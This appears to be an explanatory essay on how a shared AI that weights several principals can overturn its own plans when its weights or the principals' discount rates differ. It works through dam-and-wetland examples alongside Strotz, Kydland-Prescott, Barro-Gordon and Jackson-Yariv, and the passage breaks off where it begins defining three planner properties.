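# Time inconsistency in the plans of a shared AI whose weights on its principals are revised

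## How a shared AI weighs its principals, and how a change of weights undoes a plan

A shared AI acts for several people or groups whose interests differ, such as the towns along a river or the departments of a company. The simplest way to trade one party's interests against another's is to give each party a weight. If the weights change in the middle of a long project, the AI may abandon or undo what it began under the old weights, and every party can end up worse off than under another plan that was available at the start. This is a form of time inconsistency, which economists know from Robert Strotz's work on people who overturn their own plans and Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's work on governments that do the same.

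The AI's principals are the parties on whose behalf it acts, which can be people, groups or even moral theories. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word in nearly this sense. Claude's principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on the model, and the users. The model should also care about the interests of a bystander in the conversation, but a bystander is not a principal because the model does not act on his behalf.

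### The weighted objective

A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for one principal. With two principals, A and B, the AI's objective is

$$W = w_A u_A + w_B u_B$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the utilities, $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights, and the weights sum to 1. At weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a gain of one unit for A makes up for a loss of up to two and a third units for B. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the same kind of sum for an assistant that serves many users at once, each with a priority weight that comes from outside the model.

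The economist John Harsanyi gave the main argument for adding the principals' utilities in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His aggregation theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the AI and each principal rank gambles by expected utility, which is the sum, over the possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability. The second is that the AI respects unanimity. If every principal finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the AI, and if some principal also finds it better, the AI does too. It follows that the AI ranks gambles by some weighted sum of the principals' utilities.

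Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive the sum for two people receiving fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each person's utility scale runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. Ann's utility for an apple is the probability $a$ at which she is indifferent between the apple and a gamble that gives her a banana with probability $a$ and a coconut otherwise. Bob's utility for a strawberry, $s$, is defined the same way.

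The weighted sum follows from comparing two coin flips. In the joint flip, heads brings Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails brings both of them coconuts. In the split flip, heads brings Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails brings Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Both flips give Ann an even chance of an apple and Bob an even chance of a strawberry, so neither has a reason to prefer one flip, and by unanimity the two are equally good. The common scale sets coconuts for both at 0 and bananas for both at 1. Half the value of the apple and strawberry together therefore equals half the value of an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob, plus half the value of a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob. Doubling both sides shows that the apple and strawberry together are worth $w_A a + w_B s$. Ann's weight $w_A$ is the value, on the common scale, of a banana for her and a coconut for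 Bob.

Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes, but later writers proved the result in several other ways. The result also holds approximately when unanimity is slightly violated. Nascimento (2025) showed in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that if unanimity fails by no more than a given amount, the group's utility lies within half that amount of a weighted sum.

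The assumption that all principals agree on how likely each outcome is is more fragile. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the theorem fails when the principals use their own subjective probabilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the deeper objection that people often cannot rank their options completely, and that utility theory alone does not justify comparing one person's utility with another's. Anyone who accepts this objection will reject the weighted sum before even considering time.

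For those who accept the assumptions, the rule is attractive because under any other rule, the AI may make a choice that is bad for every member of the population. A forum post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, presents this as a warning to designers (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to build an AI around what people would want on reflection). But this protection applies only to a single set of weights, and the theorem doesn't require the weights to stay the same from year to year.

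### Where the weights come from

The theorem also doesn't settle what the weights should be. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that a person who did not know whose life he would lead should give each life the same chance. In practice, principals might bargain over the weights before they agree to share a system, in which case the party with the better alternative to sharing will probably get more weight. They might also vote on the weights, and then the next election can change them. Where the principals are moral theories, the natural source of the weights is credence, the degree of belief between 0 and 1 that somebody has in each theory.

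The best-known scheme for turning credences in moral theories into influence is the moral parliament, which Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, offered as a metaphor that "seems to get things roughly right". Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain for support and then vote. The option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates act as if an option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, so a bloc with 51% doesn't have absolute power. Under this scheme, someone who gives 90% credence to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the sum of happiness, would live mostly selfishly. He might still donate some of his income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would give up their say on other matters to get that.

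Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate the idea with a diner named Kira. She gives 40% credence to a view on which only human welfare matters, 30% to one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a flat prohibition on pork. If she follows her likeliest theory, she orders the pork pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders linguine with clams, at 50%. In a parliament of 100 delegates, 60 would strongly oppose the pork pie and ten would strongly oppose the clams, but none would strongly object to the lentil curry. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the curry, though few of them rank it first. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes an automated version that could steer an AI, with delegates split 40/30/30 among utilitarianism, Kantianism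 and virtue ethics.

A parliament differs from the weighted sum. Using credences as the weights in that sum is called maximising expected choiceworthiness, and Newberry and Ord object that it tends to pick extreme options, which one theory values highly and another finds barely conscionable. Bargaining is meant to find a compromise. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023) model moral uncertainty as a negotiation among parts of the agent committed to different theories. Instead of voting, they use a version of the Nash solution, a standard rule that in its basic form picks the option with the largest product of the parties' gains. They leave open whether this is better than a suitably scaled weighted sum.

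Parliaments have trouble with decisions over time even when nobody's credences change. Newberry and Ord concede that a parliament that makes narrow decisions separately can produce a series of choices that every theory ranks below another series it could have chosen. This happens because delegates cannot trade a decision they care little about today for one they care a great deal about tomorrow. A single session on all the choices of a lifetime would solve this, but it would be intractable.

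### Plans and the passage of time

A plan is a course of action over several dates, including what the AI will do if particular events occur. Reweighting is a change in the weights after a plan has begun. One outcome Pareto-dominates another when it is better for at least one principal and worse for none.

A plan is time-consistent if it was best when the AI made it and is still best at every later date, provided that nothing unforeseen has happened. If engineers unexpectedly find a fault line under a half-built dam, abandoning the dam is sensible and does not show that the plan was time-inconsistent. Time consistency differs from time invariance, which means ranking futures the same way whatever the date of evaluation.

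Impatience, like reweighting, can undo a plan. A discount factor is the fraction of its value that a benefit keeps when it comes one period later. At a yearly factor of 0.9, a benefit of 10 counts for 9 if it arrives next year and 8.1 if it arrives the year after. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes people who discount in such a way that they come to prefer a small reward over a larger, later one as the small one draws near. They plan to save for retirement but, at each opportunity, spend the money on one more indulgence.

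### The dam and the wetland

Suppose A and B share a valley, and an AI manages the land for them. A wants a dam and B wants a wetland. The AI could also build a mixed scheme as a compromise, but once built, it would be too expensive to convert into anything else. The AI can convert a half-built dam to a wetland, or a half-made wetland to a dam, at a loss. The payoffs below cover the whole life of each project and already include any discounting, so impatience does not affect the analysis.

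| Course | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Score at weights 0.7/0.3 | Score at weights 0.3/0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 10 | 2 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| Wetland | 2 | 10 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| Mixed scheme | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Dam begun, then converted to wetland | 1 | 7 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Wetland begun, then converted to dam | 7 | 1 | 5.2 | 2.8 |

At first, A's weight is 0.7 and B's is 0.3. The dam scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, ahead of the mixed scheme at 6.5 and the wetland at 4.4. The AI is a naive planner, meaning it plans as if its weights will never change, so it starts the dam.

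Then the weights swap, so that A counts for 0.3 and B for 0.7. The river and the principals' preferences stay the same. Starting afresh on the wetland would score 7.6, but the half-built dam in the valley rules that out. Finishing the dam scores 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, and converting it scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 7 = 5.2, so the AI converts it.

A ends with 1 and B with 7. A wetland from the start would have given A 2 and B 10, so it Pareto-dominates what they got. Even B, whom the reweighting favoured, is worse off. The reverse change also leaves both worse off. If an AI begins a wetland with weights of 0.3 on A and 0.7 on B, and the weights then change to 0.7 and 0.3, it will convert the wetland to a dam and deliver (7, 1), when a dam from the start would have delivered (10, 2).

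Starting the dam was right under the weights then in force, 0.7/0.3, and converting it was right under the later weights, 0.3/0.7. B in particular is much better off with the conversion (7) than with a finished dam (2). But the two decisions together left A worse off by 1 and B by 3 than a wetland at once would have. An AI with constant weights would not have chosen that sequence from the start, because the immediate wetland scores higher under any weights. An AI can therefore satisfy Harsanyi's conditions on each date and still, over the two dates together, bring about the kind of outcome that the weighted sum was supposed to rule out.

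A plan can survive a modest change of weights if converting it partway through loses enough value. The AI converts the dam only if A's weight falls below 5/14, or about 0.36. At a weight of 0.4, a wetland would have been the best project to start, with a score of 6.8. But once the dam is under way, finishing it scores 5.2 and converting it scores 4.6, so the AI finishes it.

The mixed scheme is the only project in this valley that a later change of weights could not undo. But it scores highest only while A's weight is between about 0.44 and 0.56, so at 0.7/0.3 it loses to the dam. This illustrates Newberry and Ord's objection that a weighted sum picks extremes over compromises.

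The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a similar case from the philosopher John Broome. God tells Abraham to sacrifice Isaac on the mountain. If obedience and his son's life are values that nobody can weigh against each other, Abraham may reasonably set out, and may just as reasonably turn back at the foot of the mountain. Yet turning back there is worse than never having left, because by then he has damaged his son's trust. This can happen without any change in Abraham's values, whereas in the dam case the AI's values do change. The AI has an exact ranking on each date, and the rankings conflict.

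### Where the model idealises

Current language models have no explicit numerical weights on their principals. Their training aggregates many people's judgments, but not by Harsanyi's formula. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports that the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores options by their place in each person's ranking. The weights in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* are explicit because the benchmark's designers set them in advance.

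Researchers can fit utilities to a model's choices, and *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models behave increasingly like maximisers of expected utility. But a fitted utility may describe what a model picks in a survey without governing what it does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes, and the fits predicted choices held back from the fitting with a mean accuracy of 94.4%. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund some outcome if the work won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome in 51.2% of decided cases, indistinguishable from chance. Work done after a plain exhortation to try hard won 76.8%. These results concern effort on short pieces of writing, and long plans may differ, but they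 are reason enough not to assume that a real model computes $W$.

The same reversal can happen without numerical weights. It requires that the AI's ranking of whole projects favours A at first and B later, and that starting work uses up resources in between. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh considerations in an overall judgment, usually giving Anthropic's instructions more importance than businesses' and businesses' more than users', though not as a strict hierarchy. Anthropic also expects to make important revisions to the document that sets this out. If a revision changed whose needs count for more, and a new model took over a long project from its predecessor, the project's principals would in effect have been reweighted.

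## Two causes of time inconsistency: unchanged goals and changed goals

The AI in the valley converted a half-built dam because its weights had changed. Economists who studied broken plans usually had a single planner in mind, and they found two causes. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of the work behind that year's economics prize, compares them. In Strotz's problem, the planner's preferences change over time, whereas in Kydland and Prescott's they stay the same and the inconsistency comes from the constraints, meaning what the planner can still achieve once other people have acted. Holding a shared AI's weights constant removes Strotz's cause but may leave Kydland and Prescott's in place.

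### A fixed goal and people who see ahead

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. It would be best for society if nobody built houses there, but if people do build, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. If people were sure the government would refuse protection, they would not build. But they know it will protect whatever houses exist, so they build, and the army engineers then put up the dams and levees.

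Suppose, using invented figures, that a group of families would gain 3 by living on the plain, floods would cost them 8, and levees would cost the taxpayers 5. The government's goal, which never changes, is the largest total for everybody. If nobody lives on the plain, the total is 0. Once the houses are up, the total is 3 − 5 = −2 with levees and 3 − 8 = −5 without them, so the government builds levees. The families foresee this and take their gain of 3 at the taxpayers' expense. If they had expected no levees, they would have stayed away to avoid a net loss of 5.

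The best plan at the outset is to refuse levees no matter what anyone builds, but it stops being best once the houses exist. Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if it is the best choice in each period, given what has already happened and that the government will choose the same way later. Building levees on demand is consistent in this sense, but it was never the best plan, because it yields −2 while the plan the government would abandon yields 0.

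The loss comes from timing. A policy for next year affects people when it arrives, but it also affects what they do this year, because they expect it. By next year those earlier decisions are in the past, and a government that decides afresh has no reason to count the policy's influence on them. Kydland and Prescott argue that this is not short-sightedness, because the government correctly considers the whole future each time it decides. They concluded that optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time, is the wrong tool for planning an economy, because people, unlike rockets, change what they do in response to policies they expect.

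Taxes work the same way. Before people save, a government would like to promise a moderate tax on capital, because a high one discourages saving. Once they have saved, it would rather tax capital heavily and wages less, because the capital already exists, while the tax on wages still affects how much people work. In a simple model presented by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the government takes all the income from capital. People foresee this and save nothing, so the tax on wages has to raise all the revenue. Both tax rates are higher than if the government had been bound by its promise.

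In the flood example one group gains at another's expense, but the problem doesn't depend on that. Stokey (2003) notes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the surprising part of Kydland and Prescott's finding was that it holds even in a society of identical households. In the tax example everybody is worse off, even though the government was always trying to help them.

### The inflation result

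The best-known application is to inflation. Kydland and Prescott sketched it, and Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 1983, developed it into a theory of why inflation is so often higher than anyone wants. Their model concerns unemployment. An equivalent version in terms of output gives the central bank the loss

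$$L = \pi^2 + \lambda(\pi - \pi^e - k)^2$$

which it tries to make as small as possible.

Here $\pi$ is the inflation rate, which the bank chooses, and $\pi^e$ is the rate that people expected when they agreed their wages. If inflation turns out higher than expected, wages buy less, firms hire more people, and output rises above its normal level. In the units used here, one point of surprise inflation adds one point of output. The number $k$ is how far above normal the bank would like output to be. It is positive if, for example, income taxes keep employment lower than is good for society. The weight the bank puts on output relative to inflation is $\lambda$, which is unrelated to the weights on principals.

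Suppose the bank makes no binding promise and chooses inflation after people have formed their expectations, which economists call discretion. The bank then has to take $\pi^e$ as given. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $\pi$ to zero gives

$$2\pi + 2\lambda(\pi - \pi^e - k) = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad \pi = \frac{\lambda(\pi^e + k)}{1 + \lambda}$$

People understand the bank's position and expect the rate it will choose. Putting $\pi^e = \pi$ into the formula gives $\pi = \lambda k$. Nobody is surprised, so output stays at its normal level, and the loss is $\lambda^2k^2 + \lambda k^2$.

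If the bank can instead bind itself in advance, people expect whatever rate it promises, so there is no surprise and the loss is $\pi^2 + \lambda k^2$. The best promise is $\pi = 0$, with a loss of $\lambda k^2$. Being free to choose later therefore raises the bank's loss by $\lambda^2k^2$.

With $\lambda = 1$ and $k = 2$, the bank's best choice of inflation is $(\pi^e + 2)/2$. It chooses 1% if people expect no inflation, 1.5% if they expect 1%, and 1.75% if they expect 1.5%. The bank does what people expect only when they expect 2%. The loss is then 8, compared with 4 under a binding promise of zero inflation.

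| Situation | Inflation | Loss | Loss when λ = 1 and k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People believe a promise of zero and the bank breaks it | λk/(1 + λ) | λk²/(1 + λ) | 2 |
| The bank is bound to zero | 0 | λk² | 4 |
| The bank is free and people know it | λk | λ²k² + λk² | 8 |

Breaking the promise gives the smallest loss, so a promise with nothing to enforce it doesn't work. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, point out that this temptation doesn't come from the policymaker having unusual preferences. Taxes and similar distortions already hold employment down, and surprise inflation would partly offset this. Even a bank that shared the public's preferences would therefore want to break its promise for the public's good. Caring more about output only makes things worse, since a larger $\lambda$ raises inflation without changing output.

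The model is better at showing that a well-meaning planner can fall into this trap than at predicting how often one will. In *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Fischer (1988) says the assumption that the bank wants output above its normal level is crucial. If $k$ is zero, the bank chooses zero inflation. He also observes that central banks in Germany, Japan and Switzerland kept inflation low while retaining discretion. After the Napoleonic Wars, the American Civil War and the First World War, Britain and the United States pushed prices down to return to their old gold parities, the opposite of what the model predicts.

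### A goal that moves with the calendar

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered one person alone, who has a fixed stock of goods to consume over a period of time and faces no uncertainty. The person works out the best way to spread his consumption and is free to reconsider later. Strotz asked whether he would keep to the plan if everything turned out as he expected, and found that in general he would not.

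The inconsistency comes from how a person weighs future dates. Strotz's example is the pleasure of drinking champagne next 26 September. The drinker may give that date extra weight because it is his birthday, and this weight stays the same as the date approaches. He may also give it less weight because it is months away, and this discount changes as time passes. Only a weight that depends on distance from the present can lead him to abandon his plan.

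Suppose the person gives a weight of 1 to the present, 0.6 to next year and 0.5 to the year after. He can have a benefit of 10 next year or one of 15 the year after. Today these are worth 6 and 7.5 to him, so he plans to wait. When next year comes, they are worth 10 and 9, and he takes the 10. He has learned nothing new, and the benefits and the way he weights dates by their distance are the same. He switches because both dates are now a year closer.

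Strotz showed that when the weights depend on how far off a benefit is, the person is sure to keep to his plans only if the weights fall by the same factor each year. He called this the harmony case. With a constant discount factor of 0.6, the weights are 1, 0.6 and 0.36. The two benefits are then worth 6 and 5.4 today, and 10 and 9 next year, so the person prefers the smaller, earlier one on both dates. An extra year's delay reduces a benefit's value by the same fraction however far off the benefit is.

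Someone who is not in the harmony case may repeatedly overturn his plans without noticing the pattern. If he notices it, he can bind himself in advance or choose only plans that he will follow.

Near the end, the paper describes a case much closer to a shared AI. A family of brothers owns an estate, and the eldest decides each year how to divide its income. Every brother cares about a weighted sum of all the brothers' utilities. Each year the eldest dies and the next takes over, as everyone knew would happen. The current head may suspect that his successor won't favour the same people, and Strotz suggests that he might set up an irrevocable trust for his favourites or give them extra while he can. A shared AI whose weights change from year to year resembles this family, with each new set of weights corresponding to a new head.

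Strotz used the brothers to argue that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals". If so, asking whether the earlier or the later self should get his way is like asking which brother should, and Strotz thought the ethical questions might be unanswerable. The same doubt applies to the dam, because calling the conversion a mistake on the grounds that it scores badly at weights of 0.7 and 0.3 favors the earlier weights. The objection that both principals would have done better with a wetland from the start is stronger because it doesn't depend on choosing between the two sets of weights.

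Governments can face Strotz's problem because their populations change. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008), in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, studied a government that maximises the discounted lifetime utilities of everyone alive now or yet to be born. As older generations die, later governments stop taking account of their preferences. This makes the government's best plan time-inconsistent, except in a few special cases, such as when the government and its citizens discount at the same rate.

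### Which cause applies to a shared AI

Reweighting alone produces Strotz's kind of time inconsistency. In the dam example, only the AI acted between the start of building and the conversion. A and B didn't move house, invest or refuse to cooperate. The AI converted the dam only because its ranking of the remaining options had changed.

The ranking of Strotz's consumer changes predictably, because everyone knows that future dates get closer as time passes. A reweighting of the AI's principals may follow a scheduled vote, but it may also come as a surprise. If the principals don't expect it, they can't react in advance, and the damage is limited to what the AI itself begins and then abandons.

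If the principals do foresee the reweighting, the AI also has Kydland and Prescott's problem. They mention a new administration that changes the form of society's objective. People revise their expectations of policy at once, so they change their behavior before the new policy arrives. Principals who expect a reweighting can do the same.

Suppose B can contribute 4 units to a joint project, which yields 10 units with the contribution and cannot go ahead without it. The AI divides the yield in proportion to its weights on A and B. (This division maximizes the weighted sum of utilities if each party's utility is the logarithm of what it receives, so that each further unit matters less. If utility were simply the amount received, the party with the larger weight would get everything.) At equal weights, A and B receive 5 units each, so B gains 1 overall. But B expects the weights to change to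 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B after it contributes, in which case it would receive 2 units for its contribution of 4.

| Course of events | A's net gain | B's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| B contributes and the weights stay equal | 5 | 1 |
| B contributes and the weights then move towards A | 8 | −2 |
| B refuses | 0 | 0 |

B refuses, so A forgoes 5 and B forgoes a net 1. The refusal is Pareto-dominated by a contribution followed by an even split. The AI might sincerely intend an even split when it asks for the contribution, since that is the best division at equal weights. But this intention doesn't help B if the AI's weights will be different when it divides the yield.

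B doesn't have to be certain of the reweighting to stay out. If it puts the probability of the reweighting at $p$, it expects to receive $5(1 - p) + 2p = 5 - 3p$, which is less than 4 whenever $p$ is more than one third. At a probability of 40%, B stays out, even though the weights would probably have stayed equal. An observer who looked only for abandoned projects would miss this loss, because the project never begins.

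The reweighting favours A, but A loses the most from B's fear of it. Kydland and Prescott describe a similar position in politics. A majority of workers might rationally choose a constitution that forbids them to seize the capitalists' wealth, because people who feel safe from seizure save more, and the extra capital raises wages. Kydland and Prescott also suspected that investors in the 1970s were holding back from new sources of oil because they expected price controls. Investors would also invest less if they expected the government to tax away oil companies' "excessive" profits in future, although the people who proposed such a tax at the time were right that it could not affect past decisions.

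### What freezing the weights can cure

An AI whose weights can never change will finish the dam. More generally, if the weights are the only thing that alters its ranking of outcomes, freezing them removes Strotz's cause completely. (An AI that discounts the future at an uneven rate could still overturn its plans in the way that Strotz's consumer does, because its weights on dates would go on shifting.)

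Freezing the weights also saves the joint project, provided that B believes they will stay frozen. The reweighting was B's only reason to refuse, and without it B gets back 5 for a contribution of 4. If B thinks the probability of reweighting is above one third, B still refuses.

Other cases of Kydland and Prescott's problem remain even when the weights are fixed, because their planner's goal never changed. Suppose the flood plain is in the AI's valley, and A and B each have a fixed weight of one half. B can build houses on the plain for a gain of 3. Floods would cost B 8, and levees would cost 5, which the AI would split equally between A and B. Once the houses exist, levees leave A with −2.5 and B with 0.5, for a score of −1. Doing nothing leaves A with 0 and B with −5, for a score of −2.5. The AI therefore builds the levees. B foresees this and builds the houses, for a net gain of 0.5.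 If the AI could commit in advance to not building levees, B would leave the plain empty and the score would be 0.

A change of weights could help here. If B's weight were below 5/16 (about 0.31), the AI would refuse to build the levees, so B would never build the houses. Kenneth Rogoff relied on the same effect when he proposed giving control of monetary policy to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. So constant weights are not always enough to make a plan hold, and they are not always the best way to get a good outcome from a planner that cannot bind itself.

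### Plans dropped because of new facts

Fischer, too, calls a change of plan inconsistent only if no new information has appeared. Suppose the fault line under the half-built dam cuts the value of a finished dam to A from 10 to 2. At the original weights of 0.7 and 0.3, finishing the dam now scores 2 and converting it to a wetland scores 2.8. The AI converts the dam, as it did after the reweighting, but its behaviour is consistent here because new information prompted the change.

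A change of weights can also be unexpected, so surprise alone doesn't separate the two cases. Kydland and Prescott deal with uncertainty by letting each decision in a plan depend on what the planner has observed. We can therefore compare what the AI does after an event with what it would have planned at the start, had it thought of that event. An AI with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would have planned to convert the dam if a fault line were found, and it later does so. The same AI would have planned to finish the dam even if its weights were swapped, because under its original weights finishing scores 7.6 and converting scores 2.8. After the swap, however, it converts the dam.

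The flood plain example gives the same result as the swap. Before anyone has built there, the government would plan to refuse levees if houses appear, but once houses appear, it builds the levees. The government had already considered this case and decided what to do, so the houses are not new information in the relevant sense.

The answer is less obvious when the weights are credences in moral theories. An AI that began with 70% credence in one theory might well have planned to follow the other if good arguments for it emerged.

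## Principals who discount the future differently

Freezing the weights protects a plan only if the principals are equally patient. If one discounts the future more steeply than another, an AI that applies the same weights every year can still overturn its own plans, even though each principal would stick to their own plan if deciding alone.

Suppose that in the valley A has a yearly discount factor of 0.5 and B has one of 0.9, and that no project can deliver anything for three years. The earlier payoffs now represent each course's value in year three: 10 to A and 2 to B for the dam, 2 and 10 for the wetland, and 6.5 each for the mixed scheme. Discounted to today, A's payoffs shrink to 0.5³, or an eighth, and B's to 0.9³, or about 73%. At weights of 0.7 on A and 0.3 on B, the wetland scores 0.7 × 0.125 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.729 × 10 = 2.36, ahead of the mixed scheme at 1.99 and the dam at 1.31. A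 has most of the weight but cares so little about year three that B's preference determines the choice. The AI expects to keep to its plan, so it starts on the wetland.

By year three, neither principal discounts the payoffs any more. The weights are still 0.7 and 0.3. Finishing the half-made wetland scores 4.4 and converting it to a dam scores 5.2, so the AI converts it. A gets 7 and B gets 1, and both would have got more if the AI had built a dam from the start. The same was true when a change of weights led the AI to convert a wetland into a dam.

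### Why the sum grows more patient with distance

*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv 2011), a draft later published as two articles, gives a simpler case with no half-built projects. Constantine has a daily discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8. They share everything they consume and decide by adding up their utilities with equal weight. Ten units of utility today are worth 10 to each of them, or 20 in all. Fifteen units tomorrow are worth 7.5 to Constantine and 12 to Patience, or 19.5 in all, so they take the ten. If both options are delayed by a day, the ten units are worth 5 + 8 = 13 and the fifteen are worth 3.75 + 9.6 = 13.35, so they plan to wait for the fifteen. But the next day they face the original choice and take the ten.

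Waiting for fifteen is better than taking ten only if a day's delay leaves more than two thirds of a benefit's value. For the couple together, the first day of delay leaves 65%, the plain average of their two factors. The second day leaves (0.25 + 0.64)/(0.5 + 0.8), or 68%, of what remained, and the third leaves 72%. This percentage keeps rising towards 80%, Patience's own factor, because Constantine's valuation of distant benefits is almost zero and Patience's makes up nearly the whole sum.

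So the couple behave like Strotz's consumer, although each of them has a constant discount factor, which Strotz called the harmony case. Jackson and Yariv prove a general result for principals who get the same utility from what they share. If two principals with positive weights have different discount factors, any fixed weighted sum of the principals' utilities is present-biased, meaning more impatient about near dates than about far ones. If a population's factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a benefit $t$ periods away keeps $1/(1+t)$ of its value. This is hyperbolic discounting, a formula economists often use for people who plan to be patient and then are not.

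Differences in patience are probably common. Jackson and Yariv cite an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man has a remaining life expectancy about 50% longer than his, which gives her more reason to save. Board members of different ages, or legislators at different points in their terms, may differ in the same way.

### Why no single discount factor will do

Giving the AI one discount factor of its own, somewhere between those of its principals, would make it keep to its plans. But it would sometimes reject an option that every principal prefers.

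In an extreme case, principal A cares only about this year (a discount factor of 0), principal B counts every year equally (a factor of 1), and the AI uses a factor of 0.5. A proposed change would raise the principals' shared benefit by 1 this year, lower it by 6 next year and raise it by 6 the year after. A gains 1, and B gains 1 − 6 + 6 = 1. The AI's score changes by 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5, so it rejects the proposal.

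*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2015) shows that if people's time preferences differ at all, every Pareto-efficient and non-dictatorial method of combining their utilities must be time-inconsistent. A method is Pareto-efficient here if it follows the principals whenever they all agree, and dictatorial if it follows one principal's preferences and ignores the rest. The theorem covers much more than weighted sums, including methods that try to maximise the utility of the worst-off principal.

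Jackson and Yariv give the proof in their 2011 draft. It starts from an older result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, which implies that a planner who is consistent in their sense must value the future with a single constant discount factor. If that factor is higher than every principal's, the planner will prefer some larger, later benefit to a smaller, earlier one that all the principals prefer. If it is lower than every principal's, the planner will prefer some smaller, earlier benefit to a larger, later one that they all prefer. If it lies between the principals' factors but matches none of them, one can always construct a proposal like the one above, which moves benefits from a middle period to earlier and later ones in the right amounts. So the factor must be some principal's own. A similar construction shows that the planner must also share that principal's view of how good each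 period's consumption is, which makes the principal a dictator. The argument needs at least three periods, because with only two a planner could use the average factor and never overrule a unanimous wish.

Voting fails in another way. Suppose there is a third principal, C, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a second proposal that adds 2 this year, takes away 6 next year and adds 3 the year after.

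| Option | Value to A (factor 0) | Value to C (factor 0.5) | Value to B (factor 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1, −6, +6 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| +2, −6, +3 | 2 | −0.25 | −1 |

A and B vote for the first proposal over no change, A and C vote for the second proposal over the first, and B and C vote for no change over the second, so the votes form a cycle. C has the median patience but does not decide the outcome, because C's favourite loses to the first proposal.

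### Planners in the laboratory

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) tested whether people who choose on behalf of others show the same bias. According to their earlier draft, 60 subjects took part in six sessions at a laboratory of the University of California, Los Angeles. Each made 38 choices between two payment schemes for a group of three people, and earned $39 on average, plus $5 for turning up.

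Jackson and Yariv assigned discount factors rather than using real delays, because subjects can borrow or save and have their own time preferences, which would have confounded the result. Tokens of three colours stood for benefits in three successive periods. A group member with a factor of 0.9 would get 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 cents for a red one and 0.81 cents for a grey one. To spare subjects the arithmetic, the main sessions showed them only what each scheme was worth to each member. In further sessions subjects saw the tokens and factors, and their choices were statistically indistinguishable from those in the main sessions. After every round the computer paired subjects at random. Each subject earned what their partner's choice gave to one randomly drawn group member, so nobody's decision affected their own earnings.

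One pair of choices had these payoffs, in cents:

| Scheme | Member with factor 0.2 | Member with factor 0.9 | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 tokens now | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 tokens one period later | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 tokens one period later | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 tokens two periods later | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

A subject who only maximises the total takes the 105 tokens in the upper pair and the 160 in the lower pair, and more than a third of the subjects did so. Over all such pairs, the published article classes three quarters of the subjects as present-biased and fewer than 2% as time-consistent (one person, in the draft). If everyone had chosen at random, the probability of so many present-biased subjects would have been about 10⁻²⁸. Roughly a third chose like pure utilitarians, and the others also gave some weight to how evenly the money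 was spread.

The result is strong evidence that people who try to serve both patient and impatient principals don't apply one constant discount factor. But the experiment didn't test whether subjects would go back on a plan. They made each choice once, between complete schemes, and never decided again later about what was left.

### Three properties that are easy to confuse

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, base their reply on this gap. They accept that a fair-minded planner cannot use a single discount factor, but deny that the planner must therefore be inconsistent. They argue that the theorem conflates three properties, which coincide for a person with a constant discount factor but are separate for a group.

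$V_t(c)$ is the score a planner gives at date $t$ to a future $c$, and $(a, c)$ is the future that starts with $a$ for one period and continues with $c$. For any $a$ and any two futures $c$ and $c'$, the properties are as follows.

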